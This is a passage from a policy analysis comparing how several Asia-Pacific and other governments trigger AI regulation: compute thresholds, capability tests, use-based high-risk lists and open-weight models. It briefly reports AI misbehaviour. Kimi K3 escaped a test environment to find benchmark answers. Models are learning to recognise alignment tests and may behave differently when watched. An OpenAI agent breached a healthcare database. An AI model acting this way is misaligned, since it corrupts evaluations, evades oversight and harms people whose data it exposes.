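In these texts, some Chinese researchers and developers reason about dangerous abilities much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but the texts are not evidence that the government requires anyone to stop at a red line.

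### India's voluntary guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which India's electronics and information technology ministry (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025, leave much of the grading for later. They call for an India-specific framework for assessing risk, based on evidence of actual harm. They also suggest that a company's liability should depend on its function, the level of risk and whether it took proper care. A developer that tested its model thoroughly could then face less liability than one that skipped the tests, even if both models caused the same harm.

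The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) describes the approach as risk-based and proportionate, and says the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the safeguards are voluntary, so any enforceable limit on a high-risk system would have to come from a separate law.

DW also reports that the guidelines favour governing applications of AI rather than the technology itself. One supporter told DW that a financial start-up in Bengaluru could deploy a loan-assessment model faster in India than under the EU's mandatory system. That speed helps the start-up, but voluntary guidelines cannot ensure that anyone tests the model before it starts assessing borrowers, some of whom it may wrongly reject.

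The guidelines do not set separate duties for frontier models. The risks that the Press Information Bureau lists, such as bias, exclusion and lack of transparency, mostly arise when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people. Evidence of actual harm is a sensible basis for grading those risks, because people have already been refused loans and jobs in this way. But waiting for such evidence is too dangerous when the risk is that a model could help someone develop a pathogen.

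India's plans include an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. The institute could test for dangerous capabilities before they cause harm, but the guidelines do not specify which test results would require a developer to act.

### The frontier rule Vietnam dropped

Vietnam came much closer to a binding rule for frontier models. The National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a draft AI law dated 10 October, would have graded systems by their intended use and possible consequences, taking into account their autonomy, reach and ability to learn. It also had separate rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Baker McKenzie traces these rules largely to EU concepts.

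Developers and providers of these models would have had to assess risks, keep technical records and give other companies the information they needed to comply. Stricter duties would have applied to a model with "systemic risk". A model could enter this class in any one of three ways:

- it had high-impact capabilities that significantly affected many systems, economic sectors or users;
- its size, computing capacity or range of applications passed a technical threshold that the government would set;
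- a new National AI Committee designated it, using qualitative criteria.

Any one condition was enough, so a model with dangerous abilities could have been covered even if it fell below the technical threshold. Its provider would have had to test it against deliberate attacks, keep reducing its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with strong cybersecurity. A provider whose model met either of the first two conditions would also have had to notify the authorities before release, and could have argued that the model posed no systemic risk. Officials could have suspended a model while they reassessed it, or banned one that broke the rules.

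The draft had gaps too. It exempted purely internal research and testing that did not affect outsiders, and the government had yet to write the criteria for systemic risk. Still, it would have attached legal consequences to a combination of capability, scale and official judgement.

The National Assembly passed a different text on 10 December 2025, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour. According to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025), lawmakers reduced the four risk levels to three and dealt with prohibited behaviour separately. The final text also omits the special duties for general-purpose models. The official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes such models as technology that the state will help to develop.

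VNA, Vietnam's state news agency, reports that lawmakers also abandoned the proposed committee. It says the law avoids rigid risk classes so that it will not become obsolete, but it gives no reason for dropping the rules on models. The need for flexibility does not explain dropping them well, because the draft had already left the technical threshold to the government, which could have updated it without a new law.

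### Vietnam's three tiers

The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 9 classifies a system by the sector in which people use it, the range of its users, the scale of its effects, and its impact on rights, safety and security. These factors do not include the training compute or technical ability of the underlying model.

In practice, a company does not have to weigh all these factors. Under the implementing decree, which Nam Dương quotes in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a system is high-risk if it is on a list that the prime minister issues. The decree's classification rules cover a model only if it is part of a specific AI system.

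| Tier | What puts a system there | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | The prime minister's list | Assessment before use, risk management, data controls, records, human oversight and periodic inspection |
| Medium | It could confuse or manipulate users who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or its output | Classification file, notice to the science ministry, transparency and explanations to officials on request |
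| Low | Neither of the above | Answers to officials if there are signs of a violation or harm |

High-risk systems also need a classification file and a notice to the ministry. Providers classify their own systems, but officials can order a new classification or temporarily suspend a system if they find discrepancies. An outside body must certify that some of the listed systems meet the requirements. Providers may assess the others themselves.

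Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems, 31 of them in transport. The others are in ethnic and religious affairs (seven), education (three), health care (two), banking (two) and court proceedings (one). The list does not include employment, the first class on Canada's list.

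Many entries depend on how much a system does without human involvement. One covers surgical robots that carry out treatment without medical staff confirming each relevant change of settings. Another covers credit scoring and automated lending decisions without independent approval by a credit officer. These entries are more precise than a listing of all medical or banking AI, and they apply the draft's emphasis on autonomy to specific uses.

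It also lets a bank get off the list easily by having an officer approve each loan. That protects borrowers if the officer checks the software's recommendations, but if the officer approves hundreds a day without reading them, borrowers lose the protection of the high-risk rules and gain very little.

Systems already in use in health care, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply, and those in other sectors have until March 2027. Officials can suspend a system before its deadline if it poses a serious risk.

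### The three tasks in China, India and Vietnam

The table applies the 2023 Chinese measures, India's guidelines and Vietnam's AI law to the model that writes advertisements, screens job applicants and could help someone make a pathogen. It leaves out each country's other laws.

| Task | China | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Duties for the provider if it offers the tool to the public | Voluntary safeguards | Marks on generated audio, images and video; a notice if content could mislead people about real events or people |
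| Job screening | None if an employer uses the tool only internally | Voluntary safeguards | Not on the high-risk list |
| Help with a pathogen | Security assessment if the public service could sway opinion; no threshold for dangerous ability | Voluntary safeguards; possible testing by the institute | No required test for the ability; duties after a serious incident |

Surprisingly, neither of the binding laws, China's and Vietnam's, requires an employer to check an internal job-screening tool for bias. Vietnam could fix this quickly because its prime minister can add such tools to the list without amending the law. China would have to widen the scope of its measures.

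For the pathogen model, Vietnam's most useful provision is its rule on serious incidents, which is separate from its tiers. The law defines a serious incident as an event during a system's operation that causes significant harm or poses a risk of it. If a chatbot gave someone working instructions for a pathogen, that would arguably meet the definition before anyone fell ill. The developer and provider would then have to fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials could also order a suspension. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) gives the deadline for a first report as 72 hours in urgent cases and five working days in others.

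This power applies to every tier, so it covers the chatbot even though the chatbot is not on the high-risk list. But someone has to notice the conversation first, and a recall would not reach copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

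## Whether thresholds pick out the dangerous models

A trigger has to identify a dangerous model before people download it, because imposing a new duty on the developer afterward does little good. It also has to avoid imposing duties on the makers of harmless models, or the rule will waste effort.

Each approach depends on a different factual claim. Supporters of compute thresholds say models trained with more compute tend to be more dangerous. Supporters of capability triggers say testers can measure dangerous abilities well enough to base a duty on the result. Supporters of use-based tiers say companies and officials can reliably tell which systems fall under the listed uses.

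### Compute as a sign of danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024) defends compute as a first filter. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, partly because attackers can misuse them and partly because more people rely on them. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid a threshold will usually get a weaker model, which reduces the benefit of evading it.

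They called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They also expected better algorithms to weaken the connection between compute and danger, though perhaps gradually.

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability may be falling quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines estimates of training compute with scores on a general capability index. For each level of capability, it tracks the least compute used so far to reach that level, and it estimates that this minimum falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year.

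At those rates, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model a year later with between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little for South Korea's threshold to apply. Under the earlier chip rental assumptions, the cost would fall from about $140 million to between $2 million and $9 million, which many more companies could afford.

These estimates are very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten. But even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only sixfold each year, a fixed threshold would soon miss models it was meant to catch. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that work better in larger training runs. That would favour compute thresholds somewhat, because small developers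 would benefit less from those methods.

Frontier models appear to be changing rapidly, judging by OpenAI's own figures. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

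Those numbers are based on the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

OpenAI may simply have used more compute, so the acceleration does not by itself show that compute has become a worse guide. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and previously unused computing power all at once. A compute threshold would capture the larger training runs but not the better methods. To allow the effects of compute and methods to be separated, OpenAI would have to publish each model's compute alongside its loss. The code sample was also small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,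 reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

There is stronger evidence that models can become more capable with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and also attributed it to reasoning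 models.

A rule can also count the compute used in training after pretraining, as South Korea's does. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024. Fine-tuning then used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, but counting fine-tuning would raise its total to at most 1.14 × 10²⁵. Developers now use more compute for reinforcement learning, so counting it makes more sense than it did in 2024, but the count will still understate how much reinforcement learning improves a model.

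OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing shared limits on loss, together with other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. A regulator would also find it hard to compare companies, because models that divide text into different units get different scores.

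Developers can also save compute through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger developer's compute without that compute counting toward its own total. But distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored close to the leading American models on popular general benchmarks but did much worse at writing software exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

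### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an unusually direct test of whether ability can change while compute barely does. It came out in October 2026, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. As post-training increased, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the public release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

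*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the comparison that followed, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%.

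Moonshot has not disclosed the compute for either version, but leaving one subject out of the training data would hardly change the total, so a compute threshold would almost certainly treat the two alike. But the failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This is good evidence that developers can alter a dangerous ability by choosing different data, though the effect was modest. The released model is still far better at the test than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

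The two generations share the same base model and differ mainly in their later training. If pretraining used most of the compute, as it usually has, hacking ability more than doubled with a much smaller proportional increase in compute.

Kimi K3 may also be below South Korea's threshold. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a security company's evaluation, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time. By the usual formula, Moonshot would have had to pretrain it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times the 30 trillion in the earlier example. Moonshot could have made up some of the difference with reinforcement learning, but South Korea's threshold may well not cover a model that can attack a poorly defended company network.

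A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds over time as algorithms improve, and to raise them if models of a given size prove safe. Both adjustments require knowing how dangerous the models are, which compute doesn't measure.

### Measuring a dangerous ability

Several organisations tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026. The most informative test was a joint one by the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it was due to publish the weights.

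The table sets their results beside Moonshot's.

| Tester | Material | What the figure counts | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Progress through the stages of an exploit | 32% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The same 41 flaws | Exploits that run code of the attacker's choice | 0 of 41 |
| UK AISI and CAISI | A simulated company network, with an attack of 32 steps | Average steps completed | 17 |
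| UK AISI and CAISI | The same network | Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 |
| Moonshot | Recent flaws in the Linux kernel, Node.js and other software | Exploits that run code of the attacker's choice | 33.3% |

Moonshot's 33.3% and the institutes' 32% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the tests agree. Both tests did measure whether Kimi K3 could run code of the attacker's choice, and it succeeded a third of the time in Moonshot's test but failed all 41 times in the institutes' test. Chance can't explain that difference, because a model with a one-in-three success rate would almost never fail 41 times in a row. More likely, Chrome's engine is a harder target or Moonshot's hints helped. If a statute set its threshold at running the attacker's code in 30% of tasks, Kimi K3 would be above it on Moonshot's test and below it on the institutes' test.

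Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3 and reported strong performance on short technical tasks, including some browser exploitation. It found the model particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. That sounds more alarming than the institutes' summary, where they stress how far the model trailed the leaders. Readers could reasonably reach different conclusions from the two reports about whether the model is dangerous.

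The tests agree better on the ranking of models. On the Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2, the previous leader among downloadable models, but well below the best American models, which ran their own code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The network attack gave the same order: GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the best American models completed 28.5. However, a ranking is not enough for a capability trigger, because a duty has to begin at a definite level.

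That level is hard to determine from so few attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The most reliable American models completed the network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, so the difference from Kimi K3 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If a model's true success rate is 10%, testers will see no successes, and so miss the ability, 35% of the time with ten attempts and 73% of the time with three. More attempts cost more money, and each attempt in these tests could use up to 100 million tokens.

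Testers can also miss some of what a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. For the American models, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide ability. But no test in July could measure what more training would add. Three months later, Moonshot had built on the same base and raised the score on its own test from 33.3% to 81%. When a developer publishes weights, anyone with enough money can attempt the same, so a result at release is a lower limit on what the model may later be able to do.

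A score can also be too high. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A tester who had not noticed would have mistaken skill at hacking the test for skill at the task.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that knows it is in an alignment test might behave better than it otherwise would. This is a bigger problem for thresholds for loss of control than for thresholds for weapons, because the finding does not show that models hide their skills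 in biology or hacking, although recognising tests makes such hiding more feasible.

METR, which published that research, has trouble measuring other abilities too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. This makes capability triggers harder to apply to the strongest models, where they matter most.

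Still, these tests showed that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A compute count could not have shown this. The institutes listed the limits of the result, including that the simulated network had no active defenders. A regulator could act on evidence of that quality if the rule allowed for judgement and did not depend on a single score.

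### Who gets to test

The institutes could test Kimi K3 after its launch. But a capability trigger that applies before release requires access to models that only the developer has, and governments have obtained that access mainly by asking developers for it.

Such access is fragile. Britain's institute is one of the most experienced in the world, but its access still depended on the goodwill of the developers and of another government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times,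 2026), citing a Telegraph story, reported that the administration had dropped its request by 11 October.

Singapore has signed agreements with two American companies. The 12 June agreement with Microsoft covers ways to test frontier models, and *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) describes exchanges of good practice and governance frameworks. The 14 October agreement with Anthropic covers safety, evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (CNA, 2026).

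Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said such work is needed because, when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". But Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, also quotes Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, as saying that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Officials can learn from Anthropic's methods and help evaluate its models, but the agreement does not guarantee them a chance to find a dangerous ability before a model is released.

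Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain on 13 October. The two countries' institutes will regularly exchange information about frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods, and they can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes Australia. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they are "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Canada may therefore hear about a dangerous model from Britain without testing it, as long as Britain has had access to it.

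Australia recently learned of a dangerous ability through an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database. The prime minister made the breach public in September. Australia's new institute cannot require developers to hand over a model before release. South Korea's law requires developers of covered systems to submit their own results, and Japan's institute has focused on publishing testing methods. Neither approach guarantees that officials will see an unreleased model.

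An institute in any of these countries can test a downloadable model as much as it likes once the model is released, but nobody can withdraw it by then. The institute may have to wait until launch to test a closed model, even though the developer could still add safeguards or delay the release before that point.

### Sorting systems by use

A list of uses avoids most of these measurement problems. The maker of a hiring tool knows that it is for hiring without running laboratory tests or counting operations. A list is also well suited to harms that arise from the use itself, such as the racial bias in the audited résumé screeners.

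It is much less clear whether companies and officials would classify the same system the same way. Most of the evidence comes from compliance records and complaints. The New York businesses that showed no sign of complying with a rule on AI hiring tools may have misread it, ignored it or correctly judged that it did not apply. In South Korea, people who deal with the rules have complained that the definition of high-impact AI is vague, but their complaints do not measure how often two readers would disagree.

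Simple agreement rates would not show whether officials label systems reliably, either. Suppose two officials each label 10% of systems as high-risk at random. They will agree on 82% of systems, because they will both call most of them low-risk (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If trained officials agreed on 90%, they would be less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The wording of a list affects how much room it leaves for dispute. Australia's proposed principles left a great deal. Vietnam's entry for lending systems that work without a credit officer's approval leaves little, but a bank can easily avoid falling under it.

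The list fails more seriously when a danger does not come from a model's intended use. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability came largely from general coding data, and nobody at Moonshot set out to train a hacking tool. A company asked to classify the model by its purpose could truthfully call it a coding assistant. Two officials could apply the list correctly and agree with each other, and both would still misclassify the model.

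### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit the time any trigger has to work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they trail closed models. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability.

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Gaps at launch were similar for earlier open-weight releases, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

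Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the private tests may cover different skills. Either way, a regulator that relied on public scores would probably overestimate these models. Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased closed models, so the full gap to the frontier is probably longer.

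Under South Korea's September 2025 draft notice, a developer would have had three months after confirmation to submit its first results. That is very little time for a regulator, but by the time the ministry read about a new danger in a closed model, people might be downloading an open-weight model of similar general ability. Safeguards on the closed model would not have kept the ability out of circulation for long, but they would still have been worthwhile, because three months gives software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

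A model's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it poses a particular danger, as Kimi K3's weak results on the hacking tests showed. Moonshot says K3's successor also remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a model can be useful to attackers without being the most capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

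For open-weight models, a trigger must operate before the developer publishes the weights, so a use-based duty on deployers comes too late. A capability test can work if the developer or an institute runs it before publication and it accounts for what others could add by further training. A compute threshold has the advantage that developers can estimate compute early, but this helps little if the most worrying open-weight models stay below the threshold.

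Open-weight developers also have fewer options once a threshold applies. They can't rely on filters or account bans, because users can run the model without them. They can remove dangerous material from training, which lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the hacking test by less than ten percentage points, or keep the weights private. A rule that required effective safeguards against a serious danger might therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

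### Evidence that would settle the claims

To find out whether compute tracks danger, researchers need the training compute of several dozen recent models, including small and open-weight ones, and their results on the same tests of dangerous ability. They could then count how many dangerous models fall below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and how many harmless ones fall above. Developers would have to report compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, and disclose any distillation. If nearly all the dangerous models were above the threshold, and this remained true for several years, compute would be a good filter, though a crude one. One of the most useful figures Moonshot could publish now is the training compute for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it is below 10²⁶ FLOP and an outside tester confirms the model's hacking ability, the Korean threshold has already missed the kind of model that compute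 thresholds are meant to catch.

The capability tests themselves need testing. Two or more institutes could independently examine the same unreleased model and decide whether it had crossed a threshold written in advance. Frequent disagreement would mean that the threshold was too vague or the tests too weak to support a legal duty. Researchers could also train models with a known dangerous skill, teach some of them to hide it, and see how often testers found it. For biology, they would have to repeat the 2025 laboratory trial of novices with current models and a larger group, because the original could not rule out a moderate benefit. The institutes would also need to retest models some months after release to learn how much ability other people had added.

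Lists of uses are the easiest to test, and a government could test one before passing a law. It could write descriptions of a few hundred real systems, ask company lawyers and officials to classify them, and measure how often they agree, correcting for chance. It would also have to follow a sample of systems on and off the list to see which ones hurt people. If serious harm came mostly from listed systems, the list would be working for ordinary uses of AI. The test would not show whether a general-purpose model could cause a rare catastrophe, since a few years without one would be weak evidence that the model was safe.

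## Why each government chose as it did

The eight governments wrote different rules, even though a model's dangers are as hard to measure in South Korea as in Canada or China. In the table below, "Seoul" means the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, "Call" means the Call for Control of September 2026, and "Paris" means the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

| Government | Trigger in binding AI law | Trigger in guidance | Frontier texts signed | Domestic developers |
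|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Listed high-impact uses; 10²⁶ FLOP plus two other conditions | Guidelines explain the law's triggers | Seoul | Naver, Samsung |
| Canada | Effect of a decision, for federal departments only | General-purpose abilities; public availability | Seoul, Call, Paris | Cohere |
| Australia | No general AI law | Any organisation's use of AI | Seoul, Call | None near the frontier |
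| Japan | Any business involvement with AI, without penalties | Likely harm; extra advice for the "most advanced" systems | Seoul, Paris | Sakana AI, NTT, Fujitsu |
| Singapore | No general AI law | Likely harm; an agent's permitted actions | Seoul, Call | None near the frontier |
| China | Offering generative AI to the public; power to sway opinion | Setting, level of intelligence and scale | None | Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek |
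| India | No general AI law | Level of risk, not yet defined | Seoul | None near the frontier |
| Vietnam | Listed uses; possible deception; serious incidents | A decree and a list fill in the law | None | None near the frontier |

In its June 2026 strategy, the Government of Canada says the country has "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", presumably meaning Cohere. This overstates Cohere's position, since only the Chinese developers are within a few months of the American leaders.

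### Reasons on the record

Ministers' statements show how a government wants to present a decision, official documents and submissions show what it had to consider, and commentators infer its other reasons. Some evidence of all three kinds is available for Canada, Australia and South Korea.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, came to office in 2025 promising not to "over-index" on regulation. He said Canada would not govern AI alone if the United States and China weren't interested, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). That December, he said the coming privacy bill would not repeat the "all-encompassing attempt to regulate AI" in Bill C-27.

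The strategy also gives an economic reason. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, which requires a gain of about six percentage points a year. The latest survey the strategy cites found 14.5% of businesses planning to use AI by mid-2026, a gain of only 2.5 points in a year. *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, describes the policy as informed by feedback from industry and other stakeholders.

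Mach (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, quotes Max Jarvie, a lawyer at Davies, who thinks the Canadian government deliberately left a legislative gap to keep the country at the forefront of AI development. Ariel Laver, a lawyer at Fasken, had heard industry complain that Canada's Act might be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. Laver adds that a middle power would struggle to keep AI companies if it had the strictest law.

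These reasons weigh against reviving a broad statute, but much less against passing a short one that covers a few frontier developers. California and the EU already have such rules, so Canada would not be acting alone.

In Australia, ministers said existing law was a flexible foundation. IAPP (2025), a professional association for privacy specialists, reports two documentary clues to why they changed their minds. The government says on its consultation page for the mandatory guardrails that feedback on them helped shape the National AI Plan. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had also recommended regulating AI only as a last resort, so that Australia would not fall behind economically.

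Neither clue shows that existing law had become better at dealing with AI in the 15 months since the industry department called it "not fit for purpose". In March 2025, Rosie Evans, an investigator at Australia's competition regulator, argued that the country might struggle to regulate AI coherently without an enforceable regime.

Business welcomed the plan, and so did the Australian Council of Trade Unions. One of the council's leaders expected the new AI Safety Institute to help ensure that products complied with Australian law before they reached the market. The institute has no power to hold a product back, so some supporters may have expected more from the plan than the government had promised.

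South Korea's choice of 10²⁶ FLOP is the most clearly documented. In a November 2025 press release on the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials said they had considered technological progress and overseas trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An attachment lists the EU's 10²⁵ alongside California's 10²⁶. By then President Trump had revoked the federal order that introduced the American threshold, but California had put that threshold in a statute.

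The ministry therefore knew about both thresholds and chose the one ten times higher. Under the earlier chip rental assumptions, a training run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, compared with $140 million at South Korea's. In the release, the ministry did not estimate how dangerous models are at either level, but it said that it put promotion ahead of regulation and wanted only the minimum necessary rules. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, hoped the decree would help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It is reasonable to infer that officials wanted to spare Korean developers, but the ministry did not say so.

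### Developers at home

One might expect a government with frontier developers to regulate models, because it can inspect the companies that build them. A government without such developers would regulate uses, because it can reach only the companies that deploy models. South Korea roughly fits this prediction, as do Australia, India, Singapore and Vietnam, which have no leading developer and no binding rule aimed at frontier models.

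Having domestic model developers does not explain every government's choice. Canada and Japan both have developers but no capability trigger. Vietnam had no leading developer, yet its 2025 draft would have regulated models with systemic risk. China has the strongest developers of the eight jurisdictions, but its extra duties depend on a service's power to sway public opinion.

Different priorities may help explain why the rules in South Korea, Canada and China differ. The presence of model developers cannot explain this alone, since all three countries have them. Canada's bill grew out of concern about biased decisions and other harms to individuals, while China's measures focus mainly on public opinion. South Korea borrowed a compute threshold from abroad and added it to a list of sensitive uses.

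Another version of this explanation predicts that governments will protect their own developers. In September 2025, South Korea's threshold covered no Korean model, which seems to fit this prediction, but it covered no foreign model either. China's filing process mainly burdens Chinese companies.

Developers do not all want the same protection, either. Cohere signed both of the 2026 texts, but its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to Anthropic's separate request that the US government loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. In The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), Gomez calls the request a red flag and warns against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them". He objects to who would write the rules and calls for a wider group to be involved.

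### Washington and the industry

If American pressure explains the choices, governments would have weakened their plans after the US government turned against AI regulation in early 2025, and several did. Solomon became Canada's AI minister that spring. In December, Australia dropped its guardrails, Vietnam's legislature passed a law without the special duties for general-purpose models, and South Korea was preparing to suspend fines.

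But AIDA died on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, so his administration can explain why Canada did not revive the bill but not why it died. Japan and Singapore had chosen voluntary guidance by early 2024, while the Biden administration was adding rules for frontier models. BSA, the software industry group, had asked South Korea to suspend companies' obligations under its Act, but the government put the Act into force in January 2026 and paused only the fines.

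The evidence of direct American pressure is also thin. Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, told The Canadian Press in 2025 that Canada was "a little bit shy" about leading on AI governance because of Trump and American technology companies. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, thought Trump's attitude made regulation harder to pass, but she also thought the Canadian government cared more about innovation. A trade agreement that named an AI rule, or a minister's account of an American request, would be stronger evidence than either comment.

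Solomon's remark about not going it alone shows that Canada was paying attention to American policy, but a government can worry about losing investment without being threatened. Canada also spoke out despite American disapproval. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada joined the September statement at the United Nations while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI.

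### When drafting began

General-purpose chatbots became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rules drafted before then are therefore likely to focus on uses, while later rules are likely to cover models in more depth.

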